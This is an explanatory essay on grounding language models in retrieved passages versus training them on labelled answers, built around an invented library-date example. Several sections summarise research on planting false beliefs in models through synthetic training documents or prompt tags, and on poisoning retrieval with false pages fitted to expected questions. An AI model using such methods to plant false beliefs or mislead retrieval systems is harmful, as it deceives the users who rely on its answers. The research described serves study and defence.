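# Grounding language models in retrieved text versus training them on answers labelled correct and incorrect

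## Answers from weights and answers from retrieved text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models answer many questions correctly, but they also produce plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers have two ways of improving the answers. They can supply facts by giving the model documents along with the question, most often through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Or they can train the model on answers that someone has marked correct or incorrect, which can teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

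### Weights and context

A model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers inside it that are set by training. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club". The model receives the words up to "the" and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made "Boardwalk" more probable. After many such shifts across an enormous body of text, the weights hold a good deal of information about the world. Nobody entered these facts individually or checked that the sentence about Oasis was true, since the training target is whatever word came next. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the usual term for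 this information, "parametric knowledge", which comes from "parameters", another name for weights.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. What changes from one answer to the next is the context, meaning the text the model receives for that answer: the question, any instructions and any retrieved passages. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the process as drawing each new token from a probability distribution

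p(next token | question, passages, answer so far).

The weights determine p, so a fact can get into an answer in two ways. Either training put it into the weights, or someone put it into the context. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* compares the two to a closed-book and an open-book exam, and "closed-book" is now the standard term for a test in which the model gets only the question.

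### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a language model with about 400 million weights (very small by today's standards), to a copy of Wikipedia.

The system first splits every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all. An encoder, a separate small network, turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). The system stores these vectors in an index it can search quickly. A second encoder turns each question into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the question and passage vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The retriever gives passage z a probability proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) is the vector of question x. A passage that fits the question better gets a higher probability,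 whether or not it is accurate. The system joins the best few passages, five or ten in training, to the question, and the model generates its answer from the combined text.

In this first version, BART read each passage separately, and the system averaged the predictions, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Lewis and colleagues also trained BART and the question encoder on pairs of questions and answers, so the method combined retrieval with training from the start. A developer today can skip that training, because current models follow instructions well enough to use passages pasted into the prompt.

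Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system on the pattern that companies now use, with one added step. After retrieval, another language model compares the candidate passages with the question and reorders them, and only the top of the new list reaches the prompt. Any of these steps can lose the answer, as happened in three cases where the collection held the right document. Asked what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019, the system replied that the documents did not specify it, because the text had been split into chunks right after the sentence that named it. Asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, it missed the passage with the reason, where the Philippines was called only "the country". In the third case, retrieval found the passage giving a defendant's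 sentence, but the reordering step dropped it.

### Missing, rare and outdated facts

Lewis and colleagues turned to retrieval because of three problems with models that rely on weights alone: their knowledge is hard to expand or revise, the source of an answer is hard to see, and they hallucinate.

Retrieval has the clearest advantage when answers need to be updated. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked a retrieval system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates were mismatched, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. The weights were identical in all four runs, so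 swapping the documents was enough to change the answers. This is useful to anyone who has to keep a system current, though the answers were only as current as the documents.

Models are less accurate on rare facts. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) sorted entities by popularity and scored the accuracy of longer texts that models wrote about them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones, and the gap was wider for the smaller models. Adding Wikipedia search results to the smaller models' context improved their accuracy on obscure entities in English.

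*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model fails to answer a factual question from its weights, the weights often contain the fact anyway, at least if it appears in Wikipedia. The researchers gave 13 models the text of an article up to the point where a fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could then produce it. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. But when asked about them in several different wordings without the article, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts unless they could first write out intermediate reasoning. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in how often models stored them, but often by more than 25 in how often models could recall them. So a retrieved Wikipedia passage may often help a strong model recall a fact its weights already hold. This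 can't be the case for facts that were never in the training text, such as those in a company's internal files, last week's news, or most of local history.

Retrieved text also makes answers easier to check, because a person can read a retrieved passage but cannot read a model's weights. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a model, GopherCite, that attaches a word-for-word quotation to each answer so that a reader can judge it quickly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial RAG products on 3,000 answers each and found few wrong answers, 64 for CustomGPT.ai and 70 for Gemini, after excluding questions deliberately written to fall into gaps in the documents. But 98% of the CustomGPT.ai errors cited sources, and all of the Gemini errors came with retrieved text attached. In most of these cases the system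 had found text that did not settle the question and had answered anyway. A reader therefore still has to check that the cited passage supports the answer and that the passage itself is correct.

### The Harrow Street library

Suppose someone asks a RAG system when the fictional Harrow Street library opened. The correct answer is 1931. The system's collection has three passages that mention the date. Passage A, from a council archive, gives 1931. Passage B, from a travel guide, gives 1913. Passage C, from a blog whose author copied the date from the travel guide, also gives 1913. The model's weights contain no information about the library, so any answer must come from the passages or from a guess.

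The set-up is invented but plausible. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) presents a closed-book test of 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources give different accounts. The facts came from little-read parts of the web.

An answer is *supported* if it agrees with the supplied passages. It is *correct* if it is true, whatever the passages say. That gives four cases:

| Passage in the context | Answer | Supported | Correct |
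|---|---|---|---|
| A (1931) | 1931 | yes | yes |
| B (1913) | 1913 | yes | no |
| B (1913) | 1931 | no | yes |
| A or B | 1921 | no | no |

If A and B are both in the context, a passage supports each year, so calling an answer "supported" means little without naming the passage.

The outcome in the third row is common for better-known subjects, because the model can supply from its weights what the passages leave out. A model with no record of the library could reach it only by luck. Fadeeva and colleagues had small models write long answers from three Wikipedia passages, then checked whether the passages supported each claim and whether the claim was true. For one of the models, Llama 3B, the passages did not support 63% of the claims, but 91% of all the claims were true. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was unsupported, more than 80% of the unsupported claims must have been true.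 (The prompt had asked for an equal mix of passage content and the model's own knowledge, so the 63% does not indicate how common unsupported claims are in ordinary use.) A checker that treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination would have flagged many true claims.

Many papers call a supported answer "faithful" or "grounded" and a correct one "factual". Researchers test both in nearly the same way, by breaking an answer into single statements and checking each one. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) split the answer "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements, about the country, the city and the year, of which only the last is true. They check such statements against the retrieved passage to measure support, and against a reference answer to measure correctness. *Listen to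 the Context* (2025), which covers questions about climate, also treats the evidence as the main difference: the retrieved passages for support, and a wider knowledge base for correctness. A program can test support as soon as the system answers, because the passages are already there, but testing correctness requires outside evidence that somebody has to find and vouch for.

A model that is good at keeping to a supplied document is not necessarily good at answering factual questions from its weights, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with documents and 30.7% from its weights, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The tests differ in difficulty, so scores on one cannot be compared with scores on the other. But the two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, which a single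 scale of "factuality" cannot explain.

How much does support help correctness, then? Fadeeva and colleagues start from an identity. The probability that a claim is true equals

P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported).

Grounding, which means making a model base its answers on supplied text, raises the share of its claims that the text supports. In a made-up example, unsupported claims are true 30% of the time, and better grounding raises the supported share from 70% to 95%. If the passages are good and 98% of supported claims are true, accuracy rises from about 78% to about 95%. If the passages are bad and only 20% of supported claims are true, accuracy falls from 23% to 20.5%. Other things equal, better grounding improves accuracy exactly when supported claims are more likely to be true than unsupported ones.

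An answer can be supported by its quotation and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested their system, GopherCite, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Human raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The raters account for part of the gap, since they were told not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, and their comments suggest they did so anyway. Menick and colleagues also point to a more basic problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does *not* cause wings to grow, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer.

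### Cases that strain the distinction

An answer can be supported by a retrieved page and still be incorrect because the page is out of date. In 2018, a 2016 page about the president of Peru supported an incorrect answer, though the page was accurate when it was written. A label of "correct" therefore needs a date. Augenstein separates static facts, like the year a library opened, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. The four cases work well for static facts, and for temporal facts once the date is fixed. Disputable facts may have no single answer to check against, and anyone who marks an answer to them simply "correct" or "incorrect" is claiming more than they can know.

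A true sentence can also answer the wrong question. Suppose the council archive also records that builders laid the library's foundation stone in 1929, and the system replies with that. The reply is true and a passage supports it, but it does not give the library's opening date. It is sensible to judge an answer together with its question, so this reply counts as incorrect. When Leung and colleagues asked their own system to summarise the facts of a defendant's crimes, it reported the verdict and the sentence instead. Menick and colleagues needed a separate rating, "plausible", for whether an answer was a reasonable reply to the question. Their model had said that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because "strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside". The quotation fully supported this answer, but the answer did not explain why the seeds are there.

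A company's own rules are different because the document determines the correct answer. In IBM Research's example, an employee named Alice asks whether she can take vacation in half-days, and the system answers from her personnel file and the vacation policy. If the current policy allows half-days, she can take them, and no other fact could show the policy to be mistaken. An answer supported by the policy is therefore correct, so grounding is enough as long as retrieval finds the right document. When Alice asks about maternity leave, the rules depend on the state or country of her office, and an answer faithful to another state's policy is wrong for her.

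The right answer depends on the user's purpose as well as the document. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) ran the same questions and passages under two instructions, one to answer strictly from the context and one to treat the context as possibly misleading and give the true answer. When the passage is false, the right answer under one instruction is wrong under the other. For example, 1913 is the right answer to "What opening date does this travel guide give?" but not to the original question about the library.

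### Labels, rewards and declining to answer

Outside cases like Alice's vacation, a system needs some way to tell correct answers from answers that merely have support. One source of that information is a label, which marks an answer as correct or incorrect. For the library, a labelled example might consist of the question, the answer "1913" and the label "incorrect".

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A label can serve directly as the reward, or developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict labels or ratings for new answers. Some reward models score support and correctness separately.

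If retrieval returns only a page about the library's opening hours, the best available response is to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Systems often fail to do this. Leung and colleagues asked their system which stock exchange a certain company traded on. The documents didn't contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system replied "The New York Stock Exchange". Luis Lastras of IBM Research says models need explicit training to recognise questions they cannot answer, and IBM Research's explainer adds that this may take thousands of examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. GopherCite declines whenever its reward model scores an answer below a chosen threshold. Declining fewer than a third of a set of short factual questions raised the share of supported and plausible answers among the rest from 80%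 to 90%. Raters judged whether the answers were supported, so these figures don't show how many were true.

All three library passages are in the context, and two give the wrong year, 1913, so a model that follows the majority will give that answer with citations. Could anything in the passages lead it to the correct year, 1931? If not, can training on labelled answers supply what is missing, and what happens if the labels are wrong too?

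## What a passage in the prompt changes and what a training example changes

Suppose the developer of the library system learns that the Harrow Street library opened in 1931 and wants the system to answer accordingly. The developer can make sure the archive passage reaches the context, or train the model on the question paired with the answer "1931". Either method may produce the right year, but they affect the model's answers to other questions differently.

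### Conditioning and training

With the passage in the context, the model computes

p_θ(answer | question, passages),

where θ stands for all of its weights. This is conditioning: the developer changes what stands to the right of the bar and leaves θ alone. "1931" becomes far more probable while the passage is there. If the next request comes without the passage, the model computes exactly what it would have computed if nobody had ever shown it the passage.

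A training step changes θ itself. In its simplest form the step is

θ_new = θ + η · ∇_θ log p_θ(1931 | question).

The gradient, ∇_θ log p_θ, measures how steeply the log probability of "1931" rises as each weight increases. The learning rate η is small, to keep each step short. After enough steps, the model answers "1931" with no passage in its context. But it uses the same weights for every question, so each step also shifts its answers to other questions.

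Some of that spillover is unwelcome. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents falsely claiming that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When they asked the model what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, its answer mentioned Relyvrio. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and putting a marker at the start of each false document made these irrelevant mentions rarer, though they remained somewhat more common than before training.

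Training on a fact may also fail to produce the spillover a developer wants. A model trained on "B's mother is A" can fail to answer "Who is A's son?", an example cited in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). That paper's experiments gave models invented facts either as training data or in context, and the models generally drew further conclusions better from context. Training worked as well, and sometimes better, once the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn in context. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that how a model retrieves a newly learned fact depends on the forms of request it met earlier in training, which offers part of an explanation. Training on a fact makes it last, but the model may use it less well than if the fact were in the prompt.

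### Where information enters and whether it carries a label

It is tempting to line this distinction up with another one, and to say that the context supplies facts while training supplies judgement about which facts are correct. But whether information enters through the context or the weights is one question, and whether it comes with a label is another. All four combinations exist:

| | No label | Label |
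|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Ordinary RAG: passages A, B and C next to the question | A list of earlier dates from the archive and the travel guide, each marked right or wrong |
| **Weights** | Further training on the text of A, B and C | Training on the question with "1931" marked correct and "1913" marked incorrect |

Further training on the documents does not separate the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. The training target is always the document's own next word, so a step on the archive passage makes "1931" more probable, and a step on the travel guide makes "1913" more probable. The blog repeats the guide's date, so training reinforces "1913" twice as often as "1931". The model learns the same conflicting dates that the context would have contained, but a reader can no longer see which document each one came from.

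Labelled answers identify which year is correct, which none of the three documents does. Someone checked the year, perhaps against the council's minutes, and training then makes the model more likely to answer "1931" and less likely to answer "1913". Reinforcement learning does this through rewards.

### Learning from a track record inside the prompt

Models can also learn within a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A capable model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often do the next one correctly, with no change to its weights.

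Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the resemblance to training is mathematically exact in one respect. Language models consist of many stacked blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes in information from the context and passes a vector on to an ordinary neural network, whose first operation is to multiply that vector by a weight matrix W. Call the vector a when the passage is absent and a + δ when it is present. With the passage, the network computes W(a + δ). It would have computed the same thing without the passage if its matrix had been W + ΔW, where

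ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly Wδ. So reading a passage is equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. The computer never makes this edit, however, and a different question would need a different one, since a and δ both change with the question. The equivalence also holds for any text at all. The travel guide has its ΔW just as the archive does, so the result gives no reason to expect that in-context learning favours true passages.

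To learn which source is right, a model needs evidence about which source was right before. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, put such evidence into a prompt. Two invented villagers forecast the river level each week, and a twenty-week log lists each forecast with the recorded outcome. One forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models then rated new forecasts from 0 to 100, and all six gave more credence to those from the better forecaster, by between 15.5 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 41.1 points (Qwen3.5-27B). The recorded outcomes act as labels, because without them the log would show how often the villagers disagreed but not which one to believe.

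People also seem to need to know the outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when participants got no feedback after each answer, an assistant's track record no longer affected how much it could persuade them.

Another problem is how much a source's record on one subject should count on a different one. Guan also had the forecasters endorse explanations of village events, such as that a summer fever came from the goat pens. Five of the six models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points, although being good at predicting river levels doesn't obviously qualify someone to explain fevers. Llama gave the record almost no weight on these questions. A developer who lists the council archive's past successes with building dates can't be sure how they will affect a model's answer about, say, the architect.

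Models also differ in how much the labels in a prompt affect their answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels on worked examples with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models of the time used the examples mostly for the format and the range of possible answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that flipping the labels lowered accuracy for large models in many model families but not for small ones, so the large models were following the flipped labels.

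Sometimes the prompt contains only a summary of the record. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), each prompt gave a multiple-choice question with four options, the option a predictor had chosen, and how often that predictor is right. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its choice carries no information, and the choice of one that is right 0% of the time must be wrong. The two models tested, Gemma and Qwen, still shifted substantially towards the named option in both cases. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that Qwen adopted wrong answers at similar rates whether the prompt called the source 20%, 50% or 90% reliable, while Gemma and Claude responded more to the number. So telling some models that the travel guide is usually wrong may not stop them from leaning towards its date.

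A model does not need labels if it can solve the earlier questions itself, because it can then mark the earlier answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of questions along with the answers of several other models, or "peers". The history, as they define it, includes no marks, but strong models still picked out the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time. They presumably judged the answers using their own knowledge, which is possible with exam questions in science and mathematics but not with the opening dates of obscure libraries.

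Small models made little use of their peers' track records, even after training, and relied mainly on the current answers. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights by rewarding correct final answers. Each model had two peers, one always right and one always wrong over five earlier rounds. At test time only, they swapped the peers so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% for a Qwen model that could see the peers' reasoning, and from 86.5% to 83.8% for a Llama model.

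Splitting the task helped. The Qwen model first saw only the history and earned a reward for naming the reliable peer. It then answered the new question using its own summary of the peers, and accuracy rose to 100%. Adding the same reward without the split made the model worse, because it found shortcuts in the current round. The name of the reliable peer is itself a labelled answer, so here labelled training taught the model how to use a record in its context. That ability stays in the weights, but the model still needs the history in the prompt of each new conversation to identify the reliable peer.

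### How the original RAG system learned from correct answers

The original RAG system of 2020 relied on training as well as retrieved text. Lewis and colleagues trained it on correct answers, and this also changed which passages it retrieved.

Write q for the question, y for the answer and d for a passage. The retriever gives each passage a probability p(d | q), and the generator, the language model that reads it, gives the answer a probability p(y | q, d). Multiplying the two gives the probability of retrieving d and then answering y. Adding up over the passages gives the probability of the answer by any route:

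p(y | q) = Σ_d p(d | q) · p(y | q, d).

In practice the sum includes only the top few passages. Training raises log p(y | q) for the answer y in the training data, so nobody has to mark which passage the system should have retrieved.

Suppose the retriever assigns weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to passages A, B and C. The generator answers "1931" with probability 0.9 given the archive passage, and 0.05 given either passage that gives 1913. The training answer is "1931".

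| Passage | Retrieval weight | Probability of "1931" | Product | Share of credit | Push on the retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (archive) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | +0.62 |
| B (travel guide) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| C (blog) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.31 |

The products add up to 0.22, the system's probability of answering "1931" before this training step. Each passage's share of the credit is its product divided by that total, so A's is 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82. By Bayes' rule, this share is also the probability that the system used A, given that it answered "1931".

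The last column comes from differentiating log p(y | q) with respect to each passage's retrieval score, and it equals the share of credit minus the retrieval weight. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, an earlier system that trained its retriever in the same way, write it as

r(d) = [p(y | q, d) / p(y | q) − 1] · p(d | q).

A passage gains retrieval weight exactly when it predicts the training answer better than the retrieved passages do on average. The archive passage started with half the weight of the travel guide, and training on one correct answer moves their weights in opposite directions.

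How much of this carries over to other questions depends on what the system can adjust. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage vectors fixed, because recomputing them for all of Wikipedia is costly, and trained only the question encoder and the generator. Since a passage's score is the product of its vector with the question's vector, the step tries to move the question vector by an amount proportional to

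0.62 × (vector of A − average of the vectors of B and C).

If the three passages are worded almost alike, this difference is tiny and the retriever has little to learn from. If the vectors carry some information about document type, training might adjust the question encoder so that archives score higher than travel guides for questions about dates, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The generator's update is weighted in the same proportions, with about 82% going to producing "1931" from the archive passage and 18% to producing "1931" from a passage that says 1913. The generator can do the second only by overriding the passage, most simply by memorising the date. One result from Lewis and colleagues fits with this. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, though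 BART may have learned many of those answers before this training began.

Training on final answers worked nearly as well as much more detailed supervision. Lewis and colleagues trained a retrieval system for FEVER, a test of deciding whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it, using only claims and their verdicts. It reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for BART without retrieval and 76.8% for the best system at the time, which was also trained on which evidence to retrieve.

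Lewis and colleagues began with a retriever that had already learned to find passages containing the answers to known questions. Guu and colleagues explain that training can go wrong without this preparation, because a poor retriever returns irrelevant passages, the model learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal for improving.

This arithmetic doesn't check whether the training answer is true. Suppose the training data gave "1913", and the generator produced that year with probability 0.05 from A and 0.9 from B or C. The archive's share of the credit would be about 0.01, and training would lower it further. In REALM's first phase of training, the targets were words hidden from ordinary text, so a passage received credit for agreeing with another text. The credit favours correct passages only if someone has made sure the answers are correct. Lewis and colleagues'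 question-answer pairs also contained no wrong answers marked as wrong.

Many later systems leave this step out. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists being able to update the documents without retraining the generator as an advantage of RAG. A strong general-purpose model, which its developer will have already trained on plenty of labelled examples, will also usually read the passages better than BART did. But if both the retriever and the generator stay fixed, correct answers about the library never change the retrieval weights, and the system can keep ranking the travel guide above the archive indefinitely.

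### Prompting, editing and training on documents

Slocum and colleagues compared the two routes directly, using 24 false claims they wrote in four classes. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were false versions of earlier events. A third class contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge; one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

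They tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and they kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites particular associations in the weights, such as changing the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For training, they used 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

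The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. In the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and training both did well on such tasks, except with egregious claims. Editing did poorly, often changing one consequence of the claim and leaving the others unchanged.

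When challenged, the model often abandoned claims it had been given in a prompt but mostly kept those implanted by training, though egregious ones were again the weakest. The researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Extra reasoning hardly helped, as a trained Qwen model that reasoned before answering changed sides in at most 10% of cases.

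All 24 claims were false, so a model that dropped one when challenged was returning to the truth. This result therefore does not simply favour training. The prompted model could return to the truth because its weights still held the original fact, which training had largely replaced in the trained model. The weights hold no earlier fact about the Harrow Street library, so a prompted model may have no better answer to give.

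Training also needs far more text than retrieval. It typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, to implant a false claim. Generating the full set of documents for one claim cost about $80 with the model that Slocum and colleagues mostly used. A retrieved passage takes effect with only a paragraph of text, and the developer can delete it afterwards.

In the most telling experiment on labels, every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning identified which parts were untrue. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning and identified the document as false. Yet training on the documents implanted the more plausible claims about as well as it did without the warning, and the warning reduced the effect only for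 egregious claims.

This fits with how the training works. The warning labelled the claim as false, but it was only more text. The model was still trained to predict the document's next word, so every step made the false claim more probable. A label counts against a claim in training only if it changes the direction in which the weights move, as it does when a wrong answer earns a low reward.

Training can also change how a model uses its context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed a false fact in a special tag in the prompt and measured a "belief rate", the share of responses that acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.09. It still used the prompt. In a related test, it acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without naming the prompt. The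 belief rate rose to 0.86 after the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag.

The test facts had never appeared in training, so the weights could not have stored them. The model had learned to use whatever was in the tag as if it were stored in the weights. The training did not favour true statements over false ones, so the model would probably state as fact that the library opened in 1913 if the tag contained the travel guide's date.

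## Why retrieved passages do not show which claim is correct

Could anything in the three library passages lead a model to 1931? A short argument suggests that nothing could, unless the model already has some idea of which sources to believe:

1. A retriever ranks passages by relevance, and a false passage can be just as relevant as a true one.
2. When passages disagree, choosing between them takes a view of how reliable each source is.
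3. The passages leave this information out, or include it only as further claims that a reader would have to take on trust.
4. So the choice rests on what the model brings from its training.

Most of this is sound. The step to training is the most doubtful, because a system can learn something about how reliable its sources are by comparing them with one another, without labelled answers.

### Relevance

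The archive's and the travel guide's sentences about the library may differ only in the order of two digits, so a retriever will score them almost equally. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that anyone who wants to mislead the system can exploit this by writing a false page to fit the question they expect.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) used a collection of 120 health documents, including ten with false or misleading medical claims, each written to be close in meaning to the test questions. Those ten made up 8% of the collection but filled 32% of the places in an ordinary retriever's top-five lists.

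### The odds for the library

Suppose the library opened in either 1931 or 1913, and both years are equally likely before anyone reads the passages. A source's reliability is the probability that a claim from it is true. If the archive's reliability is 0.9, it gives 1931 with probability 0.9 when the library opened in 1931, and with probability 0.1 when it opened in 1913. By Bayes' rule, reading 1931 in the archive passage multiplies the odds on that year by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

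The travel guide and the blog each have a reliability of 0.6. Each gives 1913, so each divides the odds on 1931 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the two made their mistakes independently, the result is 9/(1.5 × 1.5), which is 4 to 1 for 1931. Different assumptions about the sources give different results:

| Reliability of A, B and C | Is C independent of B? | Odds, 1931 to 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | yes | 4 to 1 |
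| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | yes | 2 to 3 |
| 0.9, 0.6, – | no, C copies B | 6 to 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, – | no, C copies B | 1 to 1 |

The blog's copy adds no evidence, because the blog would have repeated the guide's date whether that date was right or wrong. The last two rows therefore omit the blog's factor of 1.5.

The passages are identical in all four rows, but the best answer is 1931 in two rows and 1913 in another, and in the last the two dates are equally likely. When two independent sources with reliability 0.6 support 1913, 1931 is more likely only if the archive's reliability is above about 0.69. A reader can't tell from the sentence "the library opened in 1931" whether the archive is that reliable.

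A simple majority vote assumes that all the sources are equally reliable, right more often than not, and independent (the second row), so a system that counts votes is not neutral. Abstaining does not avoid the problem either. "I don't know" is a sensible reply at 1 to 1, but at 6 to 1 it discards a good source.

### What a passage can reveal about its source

The archive passage might begin "According to the council's minutes for 1931", but the blogger could have typed the same words. A reader who treats the phrase as a reason to believe the passage is already assuming that the passage's description of its source is true.

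A web address is harder to fake, at least when the retrieval system, not the page's author, attaches it. It identifies the source but does not show how often that source is right. A reader who sees that a page comes from a council archive must already know something about councils and archives to conclude that the page is probably accurate about council buildings.

A model that reasons well can reject some false passages without knowing anything about their sources, but only when the falsehoods contradict each other or what the model knows. If the travel guide also gave the architect's birth year as 1920, no careful reader would accept that the library opened in 1913. But swapping two digits in the opening date of an obscure library creates no such contradiction.

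The context could also include a record of how often each source has been right, like the log of river forecasts in Guan's experiment, but someone must already have checked the sources' claims to produce that record.

### Reliability set by hand

A developer can supply the missing information directly. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave each type of source a weight based on their own judgement of its credibility in health matters: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system first collects the passages closest to the question, then reorders them by

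score = similarity × weight of the source type.

Reordering only slightly reduced the number of false documents in the top-five lists for ten questions, from 16 to 14 out of 50 places. For two of the questions, it increased the number. The share of retrieved documents that were on topic rose much more, from 48% to 72%, but an on-topic document can still be false. With only ten questions, both results are weak evidence.

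False documents labelled as coming from a reputable type of source were harder to move down the ranking. The method relies on these labels, so someone has to make sure they are accurate. It also changes only the order of the passages, so if all three library passages reach the top five, the model still reads two that give 1913.

### Reliability learned from agreement

Hand-set weights are consistent with the argument, since a person supplies the information that the passages lack. A better objection is that nobody needs to supply it. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the error rates of several observers, such as doctors assessing the same patients, when no one knows the right answers. Database researchers later applied similar ideas to websites that contradict each other, calling this "truth discovery". The basic procedure guesses the answers, scores each source against those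 guesses, gives more weight to the sources that scored well, and then guesses again.

An invented example shows how this can overturn a majority. Suppose the archive, the travel guide and the blog each give opening dates for ten buildings, and assume for now that the blogger does independent research. The archive agrees with only the guide on five buildings and with only the blog on four. The tenth building is the library, for which the guide and the blog give 1913 and the archive gives 1931.

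The first round is a plain majority vote, so the library goes to 1913. Measured against these votes, the archive is right on nine of the ten buildings, the guide on six and the blog on five. Hwang and colleagues turn such a score w into a voting weight with the formula

v = N · w − 1,

where N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, here three. A source that does no better than picking one of three answers at random gets a weight of zero. The archive's weight is 1.7, the guide's 0.8 and the blog's 0.5. In the second round, the archive outvotes the other two on the library by 1.7 to 1.3, and the answer changes to 1931. The archive now has a perfect score, and further rounds change nothing. The procedure reached the right year although most sources had it wrong and nobody labelled an answer.

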